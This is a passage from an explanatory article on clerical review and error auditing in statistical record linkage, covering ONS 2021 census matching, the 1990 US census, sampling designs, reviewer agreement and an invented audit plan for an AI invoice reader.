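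The review zone was only one of several queues. The planners also expected that clerks would receive about 84,000 pairs of households and that about 65,000 survey records would still be unmatched at presearch. At the rehearsal speeds, going through the household pairs once would take roughly 3,200 hours, and going through the unmatched records once would take roughly 3,600. With the 3,500 hours for the review zone, the total is more than nine weeks' work for 37 people. Tomlin and Edwards say all the matching had to be done in eight weeks.

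ONS met the deadline, probably because the 2021 data left far less for clerks to do than the 2011 figures suggested. The survey produced about 460,000 person records for matching, compared with about 710,000 in 2011. At the end, 12,221 had no match, compared with 59,527 in 2011. Clerks made 22,527 matches, less than a third of the 75,709 the plan had allowed for. The clerks could also start before the final data arrived, because ONS reran its software whenever it received more records. An agency that sizes its team from an old census could just as easily hire too few people.

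### What the 1990 US census saved

The US Census Bureau had a similar job in 1990, matching its census to a follow-up survey. According to the slides *Discussion of "Entity Resolution"*, better parameters for the match weight cut the clerical review region by two-thirds, with "only 200 individuals instead of 600". These individuals appear to be clerks rather than people whose census records needed review, since Winkler (2001), in *Record Linkage Software and Methods for Merging Administrative Lists*, gives the same two figures as numbers of clerks.

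| Method | Clerks | Months | Share matched by computer | False match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 3,000 | 6 | 0% | 5% |
| 1988 method | 600 | 1.5 | 70% | 0.5% |
| 1990 method | 200 | 1.5 | 75% | 0.2% |

Only the last row describes an actual team. Winkler scaled up the figures in the other two rows from samples, so the fall from 600 to 200 is from an estimate to an actual workforce. According to Winkler's 2018 report, the 200 people also did field follow-up in addition to reviewing pairs on a screen, which could mean visiting a household to get a missing name or age. The estimate for matching by hand is even less certain, because *Overview of Record Linkage and Current Research Directions* (Winkler, 2006) puts it at 3,000 people for three months instead of six. By that figure, the 1990 method used about a thirtieth of the labour of matching by hand, rather than a sixtieth.

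The share matched by computer rose by only five percentage points, which seems too little to explain a two-thirds cut in clerks. The rest of the saving probably came from better parameters, which let the software reject more of the non-matches that make up most of a review zone. In the 1990 review zone, only one pair in 40 was a true match in suburban areas, and one in ten in cities.

The best parameters differed from place to place, so the software estimated them separately in each of about 500 regions. Early versions of the program took up to 36 hours per region, far too slow for a job that had to be finished in weeks. Two statisticians spent a year rewriting it, and the final version took at most 20 minutes per region. The rewrite took 24 person-months, while another 400 clerks would have supplied 600 person-months over six weeks. This comparison somewhat overstates the labor saved, because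 the program was one part of a linkage system that about 15 people had been developing since 1984.

### Why the accuracy target comes first

Both agencies decided how accurate the matching had to be before they decided how many people to hire. In 1990, the method for estimating the population required a false match rate of at most 0.5%. Census Bureau staff expected matching by hand to produce a rate of 5%, so hiring more clerks could not have brought it within the limit. ONS likewise based its precision and recall targets on what the population estimate required, then had to find a way to meet them in the time available.

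ONS responded mainly by improving the automatic stage. On the same 2011 data, it raised the recall of its automatic methods from 70% to 90% without losing precision. With about 650,000 true matches in the file, that leaves roughly 130,000 fewer for people to find. Plachta and Tomlin explain in *Household Matching for the 2021 Census* that the software had to match more because ONS wanted to publish within a year of census day instead of 16 months, and searching by hand was too slow.

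ONS also made the remaining clerical work easier. In 2011, a clerk with an unmatched survey record had to search the census for a match, a task Tomlin and Edwards describe as "here's a record, can you find a match?" In 2021, presearch presented the most likely candidates, and the clerk only had to choose one or reject them all.

If presearch still missed too many matches after tuning, ONS planned to go back to searching by hand for every unmatched record rather than relax the target. On the 2011 figures, that meant about 60,000 searches, which would have taken the 37 matchers three weeks at presearch speed and longer by hand.

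Scotland's Census has even less room to shorten its review queue, because whenever the software leaves a survey record unlinked, staff check it against similar census records. It has no lower threshold to raise, so it can finish sooner only by linking more records automatically, speeding up the checks or adding staff.

### When the deadline comes first

If neither the deadline nor the size of the team can change, the thresholds have to limit how many pairs go to a person. That limit is the available hours multiplied by the review speed, divided by the number of reviews per pair.

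Suppose the 37 matchers in the staffing example had two weeks for the review zone instead of four. They could review about 42,300 pairs. Raising the lower threshold to 17 would leave 42,285, so the queue would just fit. ONS would then have to accept the 15,824 rule matches scoring between 15.5 and 17 without a full check. That would be fairly safe, as only seven of those matches were false in the trial. Rejecting the 24,352 pairs with no rule match is riskier because nobody would have looked at them, and any true matches among them would have to be found in the later stages.

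In 1990, the Census Bureau had three to six weeks to match the whole country and provide estimates required by law. Winkler says this left no time for clerical review in each region to help set the matching parameters. The Bureau also couldn't reuse one region's parameters in another, because the best values varied too much. It had to rely on software that estimated the parameters without any record pairs already known to match or not.

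Agencies can also save time by reviewing a sample. The Australian Bureau of Statistics paper *Sampling-Based Clerical Review Methods in Probabilistic Linking* (2011) proposes acceptance sampling, a technique from factory inspection, to greatly reduce clerical work. An inspector checks a random sample from a batch and accepts the whole batch if the sample contains few enough errors. This suits batches in which nearly all the pairs have the same status. It works badly in the middle of the review zone, where accepting or rejecting a whole batch would misclassify many pairs.

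Lam, Imaz Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Designing An Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review Strategy*, measured how a smaller review budget affects estimates of linkage error. Their design sets a margin of error for each band of scores, then adjusts all the margins together until the sample fits the budget. They tested it on about 478,000 candidate pairs from a file of 50,000 records. Cutting the share reviewed from about 23% to 7% would save roughly 1,900 hours at 40 reviews an hour, but it about doubled the error in the overall estimate, to 9.3%. Estimates stayed largely accurate for the highest-scoring pairs, while errors grew most in the middle bands, where matches and non-matches are mixed.

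## How do agencies measure the errors that remain?

Clerks see only the pairs sent to them for review, so they can't correct or count the mistakes the software makes when it accepts or rejects pairs by itself. To estimate how many of these mistakes there are, agencies check a random sample of finished decisions, called an audit sample.

*Sampling Procedures for Assessing Accuracy of Record Linkage* (Smith, Gammon and colleagues, 2016) compares a software-only rerun of the 2011 census match with the original matches. The software made 619,458 links, of which 0.22%, or nearly 1,400, were false. It also rejected just over 4 million pairs, of which about 16,000 were true matches, so checking only the accepted links would have missed most of the errors.

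Some audits leave out the confident decisions. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) describes a database that combines aviation accident records from many countries. Its compilers checked 200 pairs of records, all from the software's scoring stage. They checked none of the records for another 7,171 events, which fixed rules had joined on a shared key alone, so the error rate for those matches is unknown. The compilers acknowledge this and say they did not measure recall.

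Rejected pairs are harder to sample than accepted ones because there are so many of them. In the ONS trial, the software rejected 49.5 million pairs, and the recall target allowed at most 1,629 of them to be true matches. Even at that limit, a random sample of 3,000 rejected pairs would have contained no true matches about nine times out of ten. Smith and colleagues set aside implausible pairs, such as a man's record with a woman's, and sample the rest. ONS instead samples unmatched survey records, and a clerk searches the whole census for a match to each one. This search can also find matches among pairs that the software never compared.

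### The 2021 audit

After the 2021 matching, the Office for National Statistics checked samples of the automatic matches, the clerical matches and the survey records that still had no match.

| Group | Total | Checked | Errors found | Estimated errors in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic matches | 425,859 | 20,000 | 1 false match | 21 |
| Clerical matches | 22,527 | 2,000 | 13 false matches | 146 |
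| Unmatched survey records | 12,221 | 800 | 12 missed matches | 184 |

The estimates scale up the errors found in the samples. Each sampled automatic match represents about 21.3 automatic matches (425,859 divided by 20,000), so one false match in the sample implies about 21 in the group. Each sampled clerical match represents 11.3, and each sampled unmatched record 15.3. This gives an estimated 167 false matches out of 448,386, a precision of 99.96%. Recall is also 99.96%, based on an estimated 448,219 correct matches and 184 missed ones.

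Clerks made 5% of the matches and 87% of the estimated false matches. They were given the difficult pairs, so their higher error rate doesn't mean the software is more accurate.

An estimate that depends on one error is very uncertain. If the auditors had found no false matches among the 20,000, the estimate would have been zero, and if they had found two, it would have been 43. ONS's 95% confidence interval for the automatic matches extends to a false-match rate of 0.032%, or about 136 false matches. For the clerical matches, the interval extends to about 254. Together, these 390 would be 0.087% of all matches, within the limit of 0.1%. ONS seems to have added the two worst cases, because this sum gives its published lower limit for overall precision, 99.913%. That is cautious, since both samples are unlikely to be so far off at once.

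ONS also checked recall independently using its Longitudinal Study, which follows people born on four dates of the year, about 1% of the population. ONS linked both the census and the survey to the study through NHS numbers and obtained 5,528 matches. The main exercise had missed three of these, which gives a recall of 99.95%. This may slightly overstate recall, because the check leaves out people whose details were too poor to find them in NHS records.

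### How many cases to check

If a proportion *p* of decisions are wrong, the chance that *n* random ones contain no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose an agency wants to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%. It needs a sample so large that, if the rate were 0.1%, an error-free result would happen no more than 5% of the time:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%, an agency needs a sample of about 3,000 cases with no errors (roughly 3 divided by the limit, 0.001). If the sample contains one error, the agency needs about 4,740 cases, and with two errors about 6,300. The size of the group hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 3,000 checks are about as informative for ten million decisions as for 100,000.

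A good system can easily fail this test. If the true error rate is 0.05%, half the limit, a sample of 3,000 will contain at least one error 78% of the time. Even at 0.01%, about one sample in four will contain an error.

Measuring a low error rate takes many more checks than showing that it is below a limit. Statisticians often describe the precision of an estimate by its coefficient of variation, which is the standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the truth) divided by the estimate. For rare errors, this is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of errors found. To reach a coefficient of 0.2, an agency therefore has to find about 25 errors, which takes about 25,000 checks at an error rate of 0.1% and 250,000 at 0.01%.

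In the 2021 household results, estimated recall was 99.78%, just above the target of 99.75%. ONS had planned for a coefficient of variation of 0.2 on the missed-match rate. If it achieved that, true recall could plausibly have been from about 99.69% to 99.87%, so household matching may have fallen slightly short of the target.

### Checking more where errors are likely

Most automatic matches are so safe that checking them at random is an inefficient way to find errors. In stratified sampling, the agency divides the decisions into groups, called strata, and takes a separate random sample from each. Neyman allocation, also called optimal allocation, shares out the checks to make the overall estimate as precise as possible. If group *j* has *N*ⱼ decisions and an expected error rate of *p*ⱼ, its share of the total sample is proportional to

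*N*ⱼ × √(*p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ))

A group gets more checks if it is large or if its error rate is high enough to make the result hard to predict. In their plan, Shipsey and Edwards apply this to pairs that a rule had matched but that scored between the two thresholds. To be safe, they assume error rates about double those in the 2011 trial.

| Score | Pairs | Assumed false-match rate | *N* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)) | Pairs to check |
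|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21.5 to 27 | 205,000 | 0.001% | 648 | 11,090 |
| 15.5 to 21.5 | 17,000 | 0.1% | 537 | 9,192 |

The plan's target standard error is 0.00375 percentage points. The total sample is 20,282 pairs, calculated by dividing the sum of the fourth column (about 1,186) by the total number of pairs times the standard error (222,000 × 0.0000375), then squaring the result. The lower-scoring group has 8% of the pairs and gets 45% of the checks. By the same formula, a plain random sample would need about 61,000 pairs to be as precise.

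ONS planned to divide the clerical matches by the stage at which clerks made them. It expected 10% of presearch matches to be false, compared with 0.4% of matches made by comparing individual records, so it planned to check 22% of the presearch matches and less than 5% of the others. Overall, it expected 0.57% of clerical matches to be false. The audit's estimate was 0.65%, close to what ONS had expected from the rehearsals.

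Neyman allocation depends on reasonably good estimates of the error rates. If the rate in the higher-scoring group were 0.01% instead of 0.001%, the standard error would be about 2.4 times as large as planned. Smith and colleagues recommend the method only when reasonable estimates are available. Otherwise, they suggest inverse sampling, in which auditors check cases in random order until they have found a set number of errors. For a coefficient of variation of 0.1, they need to find about 102 errors, almost regardless of the error rate. But they can't know in advance how many checks that will take. It takes about 10,000 if the error rate is 1%, and about 100,000 if it is 0.1%.

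They also looked for characteristics that predict errors and so might make useful groups. False matches depended most on which method made the link and how hard the area was to count. Missed matches depended on the score and were more common when the record lacked age or sex, or when the person was over 65.

Agencies still have no standard way to choose the groups or the sample sizes. In *QUAIL*, Linaker, Maizey and colleagues (2026) say that linkage projects seldom adopt standardised quality checks, and describe tools meant to change this. In *Developing a generalisable stratification approach for clerical review of linked data*, Maizey, Platcha and colleagues (2024) set out to have software choose the score groups from the data instead of using fixed cut-offs.

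### When the error rate is close to the limit

A recall of 99.75% allows one missed match for every 399 the agency finds. On the 2011 figures, about 2.7% of the roughly 60,000 unmatched survey records could have had a match in the census and the agency would still have met the target. In its plan, the ONS calculates how many unmatched records clerks would have to check for matches to be 95% sure that the true share with a match was below this limit.

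The calculation is Bayesian. It starts with a probability distribution for the missed-match rate and updates it as results arrive. The distribution is a beta distribution, defined by two numbers, and the starting point, beta(1, 1), treats every rate as equally likely. Each missed match that a clerk finds adds one to the first number, and each search that finds nothing adds one to the second. A trial sample of 800 records with 18 missed matches gives beta(19, 783). The final sample is large enough when 95% of the distribution lies below the limit.

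| True missed-match rate | Searches with no earlier information | Searches after a trial with 18 in 800 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.67% | 470 | 360 |
| 2.00% | 950 | 640 |
| 2.17% | 1,580 | 1,000 |
| 2.33% | 3,170 | 2,020 |
| 2.50% | 9,730 | 7,000 |
| 2.67% | all 60,000 | all 60,000 |

The required sample grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance to the limit, so halving the distance requires four times as many searches. With 18 missed matches in the trial, ONS expected to need about 2,000 further searches. With 19 it would have needed around 3,200, and with 20 around 9,000.

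In 2021 there were far fewer unmatched records, so up to 9.2% of them could be missed matches and still meet the target. The audit found that only 1.5% were, which is probably why ONS searched for only 800 records instead of the planned 2,000.

### Dividing the sample more finely

The overall error rate can be low even when the rate for a particular score range or group of people is high. Lam and colleagues tried to reliably estimate the error rate for many small groups at once. They split 478,000 pairs into ten score bands, then divided each band by which fields agreed, how ambiguous the record was, and gender. Their two designs reviewed about 23% and 7% of the pairs.

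Their measure of ambiguity has two parts. One is the probability that a record matches anyone. The other, called conditional perplexity, is the effective number of plausible candidates if it does. A record with one obvious match has a perplexity close to 1, while a record for John Doe with three equally good candidates has a perplexity of 3. In the test file, 16,716 records almost certainly had a match and had about one candidate each, but a group of 293 records averaged 77 candidates. The most ambiguous records get tighter margins of error, and so more checks.

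The sample size for a group of *N* pairs, with an expected match rate *p* and a margin of error *w*, is

*n* = *z*²*p*(1 − *p*)*N* ÷ (*z*²*p*(1 − *p*) + *w*²(*N* − 1))

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With an expected rate of 50% and a margin of five percentage points, a group of 1,000 pairs needs 278 checks. A group of 20 needs all 20. Fine divisions create many small groups, which helps explain why the larger design had to review nearly a quarter of the pairs.

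The table gives the average error in the estimated match rate, in percentage points, for some of the score bands.

| Score band | True match rate | Error when reviewing 23% | Error when reviewing 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.17% | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 4.5% | 7.3 | 13.5 |
| 5 | 27.0% | 11.4 | 23.3 |
| 7 | 72.5% | 5.5 | 12.3 |
| 9 | 98.2% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 (highest) | 99.99% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

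The smaller design was useless in the fifth band, where its estimate missed a rate of 27% by 23 percentage points. It also represented the mix of agreement patterns less well. In the top band, 60% of the sample would have had to change to match the true mix, up from 41%. Accuracy on the mix of men and women worsened by 4 to 11 points, but the share of ambiguous records hardly changed.

Reviewing fewer pairs may not have caused all of this error. A plain random sample of 34,263 pairs, the size of the smaller design, would normally estimate the overall match rate of about 48% to within half a percentage point. Lam and colleagues report an average error of 9.3 points, with 9.4 in the worst of five runs. If chance were responsible, the runs would have differed much more. The likelier cause is a bias in how the design selects or weights the pairs, so the test is weak evidence of how much accuracy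 is lost by reviewing fewer pairs.

The expected match rates were also inaccurate. Lam and colleagues took them from the linkage software, which gave pairs in the sixth band an average match probability of 2%, although 71% were matches. An agency could take these rates from an earlier audit instead. The test also assumed that reviewers never make mistakes. In *Measuring the Quality of a Probabilistic Linkage through Clerical-Reviews*, Abeysundera, Akpoué and colleagues allow for such mistakes by having several people review the same pairs independently.

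### Estimating errors without clerks

Some statisticians want to avoid the cost of clerical samples. In *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews*, Dasylva, Goussanou and Nambeu (2024) estimate errors from the number of links each record receives. The simplest form of the method applies when one file is a complete census with no duplicates, so every survey record has exactly one true match.

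Suppose, with invented figures, that the software links 10,000 survey records to such a census and can give each record any number of links.

| Links from the survey record | Records |
|---|---|
| None | 476 |
| One | 9,060 |
| Two or more | 464 |

The software made errors even though the number of links equals the number of people, 10,000. Each of the 476 records with no link must have a missed match, and each of the 464 with several links must have at least one false match. A record with a single link may be correct, or the software may have missed the true match and made a false one.

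To separate these cases, the method assumes that each record gets its true link with probability *p*, and that its number of false links follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, with mean *λ*. The average number of links per record is then *p* + *λ*, here 1.0, and the share of records with no link is (1 − *p*)e^(−*λ*), here 0.0476. Solving these two equations gives *p* = 0.95 and *λ* = 0.05. Recall is *p*, or 95%, and precision is *p* ÷ (*p* + *λ*), also 95%. About 24 of the records with one link have the wrong one.

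Unlike many other models, this one doesn't assume that agreements on different fields are independent. But it assumes that the software judges each pair without looking at any others, so it doesn't fit linkage that limits each record to one link or, as the ONS does, checks whether a record has a second plausible partner. Records with common names get more false links, so Dasylva and colleagues let the rates differ between hidden classes of records. If the census is incomplete, *p* becomes the census coverage multiplied by the recall, and the simple model can't separate them unless one is known.

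Simulations compared several methods using a population of 100,000 people, two lists that each covered 90% of them, and errors in names and dates of birth. The table gives the average error in estimated coverage when agreement on one field was not independent of agreement on others.

| Method | All true matches linked | 0.4% of true matches missed |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore linkage errors | −5.0% | −4.3% |
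| Model that assumes independent fields | −7.8% | −3.5% |
| Two methods using a sample of 1,000 reviewed pairs | +1.7% and +1.0% | +1.8% and +1.2% |
| Number of links per record | −0.004% | −0.4% |
| Number of links under several linkage rules | −0.1% | −0.1% |

The simple version assumed perfect recall, so missing 0.4% of the matches lowered the coverage estimate by 0.4%. The version with several rules avoids this by comparing, for example, how many links agree on surname but not on date of birth. Both did better than the methods based on clerical review, but those methods had only 1,000 reviewed pairs, and the simulated data largely met the model's assumptions.

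The approach is weakest where false matches are most likely. *A New Model for the Automated Identification of Duplicate Records* (Dasylva and Goussanou, 2022) used a related model to look for people who appeared twice in an artificial census. The model worked well for rare surnames. For the most common ones, when only 2% of people had a second record, it overestimated the share of records with a linked duplicate by 28%. With so few real duplicates, it could not reliably distinguish them from records of different people who shared a name and date of birth.

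Another approach is to add invented people to one of the files. *False Discovery estimation in Record Linkage* (2025) borrows this idea from protein research, where scientists add decoy sequences to a database to see how often their software matches them by mistake. Any link to an invented person must be false, so the number of such links helps to estimate the share of false links among real people. The invented people have to be about as easy to confuse with other records as real people are. *Causal Record Linkage* (2026) warns that estimates of the share of false links become unstable in small files.

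### An audit plan for 100,000 documents a month

The same sampling methods work for AI output. Suppose an AI system reads invoices and accepts 100,000 a month without review. The company wants at most 0.5% of them, or 500, to have a wrong total. All the figures in this plan are invented. The company groups the invoices by the system's confidence and by whether the supplier's layout is new.

| Group | Invoices | Expected error rate | Neyman share of 2,000 checks | Checks in the plan |
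|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known layout, confidence above 0.99 | 80,000 | 0.05% | 967 | 3,000 |
| Known layout, lower confidence | 15,000 | 0.5% | 572 | 600 |
| New layout | 5,000 | 3% | 461 | 500 |

The plan gives the high-confidence group three times its Neyman share. If 967 checks found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.31%. That would mean nearly 250 wrong invoices, half of the company's allowance. If 3,000 checks found no errors, there could be at most about 80 wrong invoices at the same level of confidence.

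Reviewers take invoices at random from each group and read the totals for themselves. Suppose they find 20 errors.

| Group | Checked | Errors found | Estimated errors | Upper limit (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known layout, confidence above 0.99 | 3,000 | 1 | 27 | 148 |
| Known layout, lower confidence | 600 | 3 | 75 | 218 |
| New layout | 500 | 16 | 160 | 257 |

The estimate is 262 wrong invoices, or 0.26%. Adding the three upper limits, as ONS seems to have done, gives 623, which is over the company's limit. But the three samples are unlikely to all be that far off at once. A less pessimistic method takes the distance from each estimate to its upper limit, squares the distances, adds them up, takes the square root and adds the result to 262. That gives an overall upper limit of about 470, so the system narrowly passes.

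New layouts make up 5% of the invoices and about 60% of the estimated errors, so the company might consider reviewing all of them. At the introduction's costs of £1 per check and £20 per mistake, it would spend £5,000 to prevent about £3,200 of mistakes. If a mistake costs £200, the same £5,000 would prevent about £32,000 of mistakes, and the review would be worthwhile.

The company also needs to check the documents the system discards. If it discards 5,000 a month as duplicates or junk, and reviewers check 800 of them and find four real invoices, then it is wrongly discarding about 25 suppliers' invoices a month. These 800 checks bring the plan's total to 4,900. At 40 checks an hour, that is about 123 hours, or roughly a month's work for one person.

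ONS could audit the census match after it finished, but the invoice reader keeps running, and its error rate may change when the developer updates the model or a big supplier redesigns its invoices. So the company should spread the checks over the month, with about 150 a day from the high-confidence group. At the rate in the example, reviewers would find one error in that group every 20 working days. If an update raised the rate to 0.3%, they would find one about every two days, and the company could investigate before the month ended.

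The audit also corrects few of the errors. The company can correct the 20 invoices its reviewers found, but about 240 others will still have the wrong total, and it doesn't know which ones.

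## How far can a reviewer's decision be trusted?

In the audit of the 2021 census match, the clerks' estimated error rate was about 130 times the software's. The clerks had received the difficult pairs, so this doesn't show that people are worse at matching.

A fair comparison would have people and software judge the same pairs. ONS's trial on 2011 data comes closest. In that trial, the software missed the precision target when it accepted more of the doubtful pairs without human review. In 2021, clerks decided the doubtful pairs, and ONS met the target.

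Agencies also depend on clerks to measure the software's accuracy. Lam and colleagues call clerical review the "de facto proxy gold standard" for judging linkage, and *How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems* (2024) reports that Statistics Canada estimates accuracy mainly through it. The auditors who counted the false matches in 2021 were also people comparing records, so both error rates depend on their judgement.

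### How often reviewers agree

In a test described in *A Simple Sampling Method* (2018), seven reviewers judged pairs from an artificial dataset, so the researchers knew the right answers. The reviewers' agreement, measured by a statistic called Fleiss' kappa, was 0.601. Kappa allows for the agreement that would happen by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

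Kappa is 1 if two reviewers always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance would produce. The percentage of pairs they agree on at a given kappa depends on how common matches are. If half the pairs are matches, chance agreement is 50%, and a kappa of 0.6 means the reviewers agree on 80% of pairs. If only 5% are matches, chance agreement is 90.5%, and the same kappa means they agree on 96.2%.

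The seven reviewers' estimates of precision and recall were nevertheless very consistent and fairly close to the true figures. This can happen because two reviewers can find the same number of false matches without picking the same pairs. An agency can therefore get a good estimate of the error rate from a reviewer whose individual decisions are unreliable.

People disagree about real records too. In *Manual Evaluation of Record Linkage Algorithm Performance in Four Real-World Datasets*, two reviewers judged at least 15,000 pairs from each of four linkages of Indiana health records, and a third settled any conflicts. The first two disagreed on 1.8% to 13.6% of pairs. For newborns the figure was 5.7%, which the researchers had expected because many of those records have a placeholder such as John Doe instead of a name.

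The 13.6% disagreement rate came from linking patients to a national register of deaths. The researchers were surprised, since the register is fairly complete, and suggested that reviewers had fewer fields to compare. But one reviewer had a disagreement rate of 59% in that linkage, while most reviewers' rates were between 1% and 5%. If that person judged 19% of the pairs and everyone else disagreed on 3%, the overall rate would be 13.6% even if the missing fields had no effect. The reviewer may have been clicking the wrong button or been very reluctant to accept a match. Training hadn't prevented the problem, although everyone had practised on the same 200 records and anyone whose decisions differed from the agreed answers on 20% of them had to do more training.

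In *Designing a standard protocol for manually reviewing patient data demographics*, Xiong and Grannis had 15 people review the same 200 pairs. All 15 agreed on 155 pairs, and outliers caused 40 of the 45 disagreements. Unanimity among 15 people is a demanding test, because if each person made random mistakes on just 1.7% of pairs, about 45 pairs would have at least one dissenter. Only five pairs seem to have divided the group more seriously.

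### What reviewers have to go on

A second reviewer can catch a mistake but can't supply information missing from the screen. Dharmawimala, Christen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Diversity of record pairs and mental models in clerical review*, using difficult pairs from a large public population database. Each sample had 100 true matches and 100 true non-matches, and the six researchers judged all the samples without knowing which pairs matched. The samples differed in how varied the agreements and disagreements between records were, and in which fields the reviewers saw. The choice of fields mattered more than the variety of pairs.

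The reviewers also seemed to compare each pair with a mental picture of a match or a non-match. Reviewers who share the same picture could agree on a wrong answer. For example, if they all expect matching records to have the same surname, they may all reject a true match for a woman who changed her name when she married. The six reviewers were linkage researchers, though, and ordinary clerks may work differently.

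ONS's *Quality issues related to linkage of administrative data* uses an invented example to show how much a clerk's decision depends on the available fields. The census lists Johnathan Smith-Jones, married, born on 1 April 1992 and living at 3 High Street. The survey lists John Smith, divorced, born on 1 April 1991 and living in a flat. A clerk can still match them with confidence because John Smith's address a year ago was 3 High Street and both households include a ten-year-old called Fred Smith. Records from the health service, schools and universities don't show marital status or who else lives in the household. A clerk who has only those records can't rule out that they belong to two John Smiths with similar dates of birth in the same area, and having three clerks review them wouldn't solve this.

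### Second opinions and "uncertain" verdicts

ONS asked for a third review whenever the first two conflicted, so each clerical decision was in effect a majority of three. If each clerk is wrong with probability *e*, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong with probability 3*e*² − 2*e*³.

| Chance that one clerk is wrong | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.12% |
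| 5% | 0.73% |
| 20% | 10.4% |
| 50% | 50% |

Voting removes most random slips but doesn't help when everyone is guessing. Suppose clerks are wrong 1% of the time on 98 pairs out of 100, and 50% of the time on the other two, where they can only guess. Each clerk's overall error rate is about 2%. A majority vote would reduce that only to about 1%, not the 0.12% you would expect from the table, and nearly all the remaining errors would be in the two pairs that nobody can judge.

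Expert matchers at the Office for National Statistics also re-checked about 15% of the matches that clerks made, which would be about 3,400 of the matches between people. They could overrule the clerk, who then received more training. If the experts chose matches at random, they would have caught at most 15% of the clerks' false matches, so the main benefit was probably finding clerks who needed help. The re-check covered only matches, so it was less likely to identify a clerk who rejected too many pairs.

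Clerks could also send a pair to an expert. That works only if they notice they are unsure, and the fastest matcher in the 2020 rehearsal rarely asked for help.

*Using linkage to assess coverage of population estimates* (Plachta, 2024) describes how ONS linked the 2021 census to its Demographic Index, which combines five administrative datasets. ONS let reviewers record a link as uncertain when they couldn't tell whether it was right, so it reported ranges for precision (99.3% to 99.7%) and recall (99.1% to 99.7%).

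The range is much wider for the links that clerks made. ONS puts their precision at between 92.2% and 95.6%. Presumably the lower figure counts every uncertain link as false, and the higher one counts them all as correct. In that case, of every 1,000 clerical links, 922 were clearly right, 44 clearly wrong and 34 impossible to judge. Kindermann, Chipperfield and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring precision for deterministic and probabilistic record linkage*, likewise say that some uncertainty remains even after clerical review.

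Dasylva, Abeysundera and colleagues at Statistics Canada (2016) strongly advise against a "don't know" option because reviewers might use it too hastily. They would rather have at least three people answer yes or no, and treat disagreement as a sign that the pair lacks information. Their advice appears in *Mesurer la qualité d’un couplage probabiliste par des vérifications manuelles*, the French version of the agency's paper on repeated reviews.

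That works only if reviewers who are guessing give different answers. Reviewers who share the same idea of what a match looks like may all give the same answer to a pair that none of them can really judge. An "uncertain" verdict would identify such a pair, provided the reviewers admit their doubts. The Indiana researchers used a four-point scale from "certain non-match" to "certain match", which is a reasonable compromise because reviewers have to choose a side but can still record how sure they are.

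### When the auditor is wrong

Errors are rare among accepted decisions, so an auditor's own mistakes can easily outnumber them. Suppose 10,000 accepted decisions include ten errors, a rate of 0.1%. An auditor finds all ten but also wrongly flags 2% of the 9,990 good decisions, which adds about 200 false alarms. The audit then reports about 210 errors, or 2.1%, which is 21 times the true rate.

If the agency knows how often the auditor is wrong, it can correct the result:

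true error rate = (measured rate − *f*) ÷ (1 − *f* − *g*)

*f* is the share of good decisions that the auditor wrongly flags, and *g* is the share of real errors that the auditor misses. With *f* at 2% and *g* at zero, the formula corrects the measured error rate of 2.1% to the true rate of 0.1%. But the correction works only if *f* is known extremely accurately. If the agency believed *f* was 1.9%, it would estimate an error rate of 0.2%, twice the true rate. If it believed *f* was 2.1%, it would estimate zero.

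Having a second person check the 210 flagged cases is usually better. If that person independently flags 2% of good decisions by mistake, only about four of the 200 false alarms will remain, leaving about 14 reported errors instead of 210. But the second check can't find errors the first auditor missed, because nobody looks at those cases again.

False alarms can't have been a serious problem in ONS's audit of automatic matches. The auditors found one false match in 20,000, whereas a 2% false-alarm rate would have produced about 400. Missed errors are harder to rule out. The auditors presumably knew that ONS had already accepted every pair in the sample, and they may have accepted a few doubtful ones as a result. Dasylva and colleagues would avoid this by telling reviewers as little as possible about the linkage, withholding each pair's score, the thresholds and the number of pairs the software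 had accepted.

### Estimating mistakes from disagreements

Agencies rarely know the right answers for real records, but they can learn about reviewers' mistakes by having several people judge the same cases. Two reviewers are enough for a simple estimate. In *Identification of randomized controlled trials in systematic reviews* (Edwards, Clarke and colleagues, 2002), two people screened each of 22,571 records for relevant medical trials. Suppose, with invented figures, that one reviewer finds 90 trials and the other finds 80, including 72 of the first reviewer's 90. Since 72 is 80% of 90, the second reviewer seems to find 80% of all trials, which suggests that there are 100 in total. Together the reviewers find 98, so both probably missed the other two. ONS uses the same reasoning to estimate the population from a census and a survey.

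The calculation assumes that neither reviewer raises false alarms. Clerks who judge record pairs can wrongly accept non-matches as well as miss true matches, so Dasylva and colleagues recommend at least three independent reviewers. They tried this on a linkage between a Canadian health survey and the national database of deaths, where three people reviewed 1,000 pairs divided equally among eight score bands. If the majority was always right, the average reviewer missed 2.97% of true matches and wrongly accepted 0.15% of non-matches.

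Even 0.15% is a lot when nearly all the pairs are non-matches. The sample represented about 1.16 million non-matching pairs, so a reviewer working alone would have reported roughly 1,700 matches that didn't exist. The linkage had missed only about 855 true matches. The 0.15% is also very uncertain. Each sampled pair in the lowest band represented about 7,000 others, so one more wrong "yes" there from one reviewer would have more than doubled the rate.

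Dasylva and colleagues doubt that the majority of reviewers is always right in the middle of the review zone, where pairs contain little useful information. For those pairs they suggest latent class analysis, a statistical method that treats whether each pair is a match as unknown. It estimates the share of matches and the reviewer error rates that best explain the pattern of answers.

In this invented example, three reviewers judge 8,000 pairs, of which 3,200 are matches. Each reviewer misses 20% of the matches and wrongly accepts 5% of the non-matches.

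| Reviewers who answer "match" | True matches | Non-matches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 1,638 | 1 | 1,639 |
| Two | 1,229 | 34 | 1,263 |
| One | 307 | 650 | 957 |
| None | 26 | 4,115 | 4,141 |

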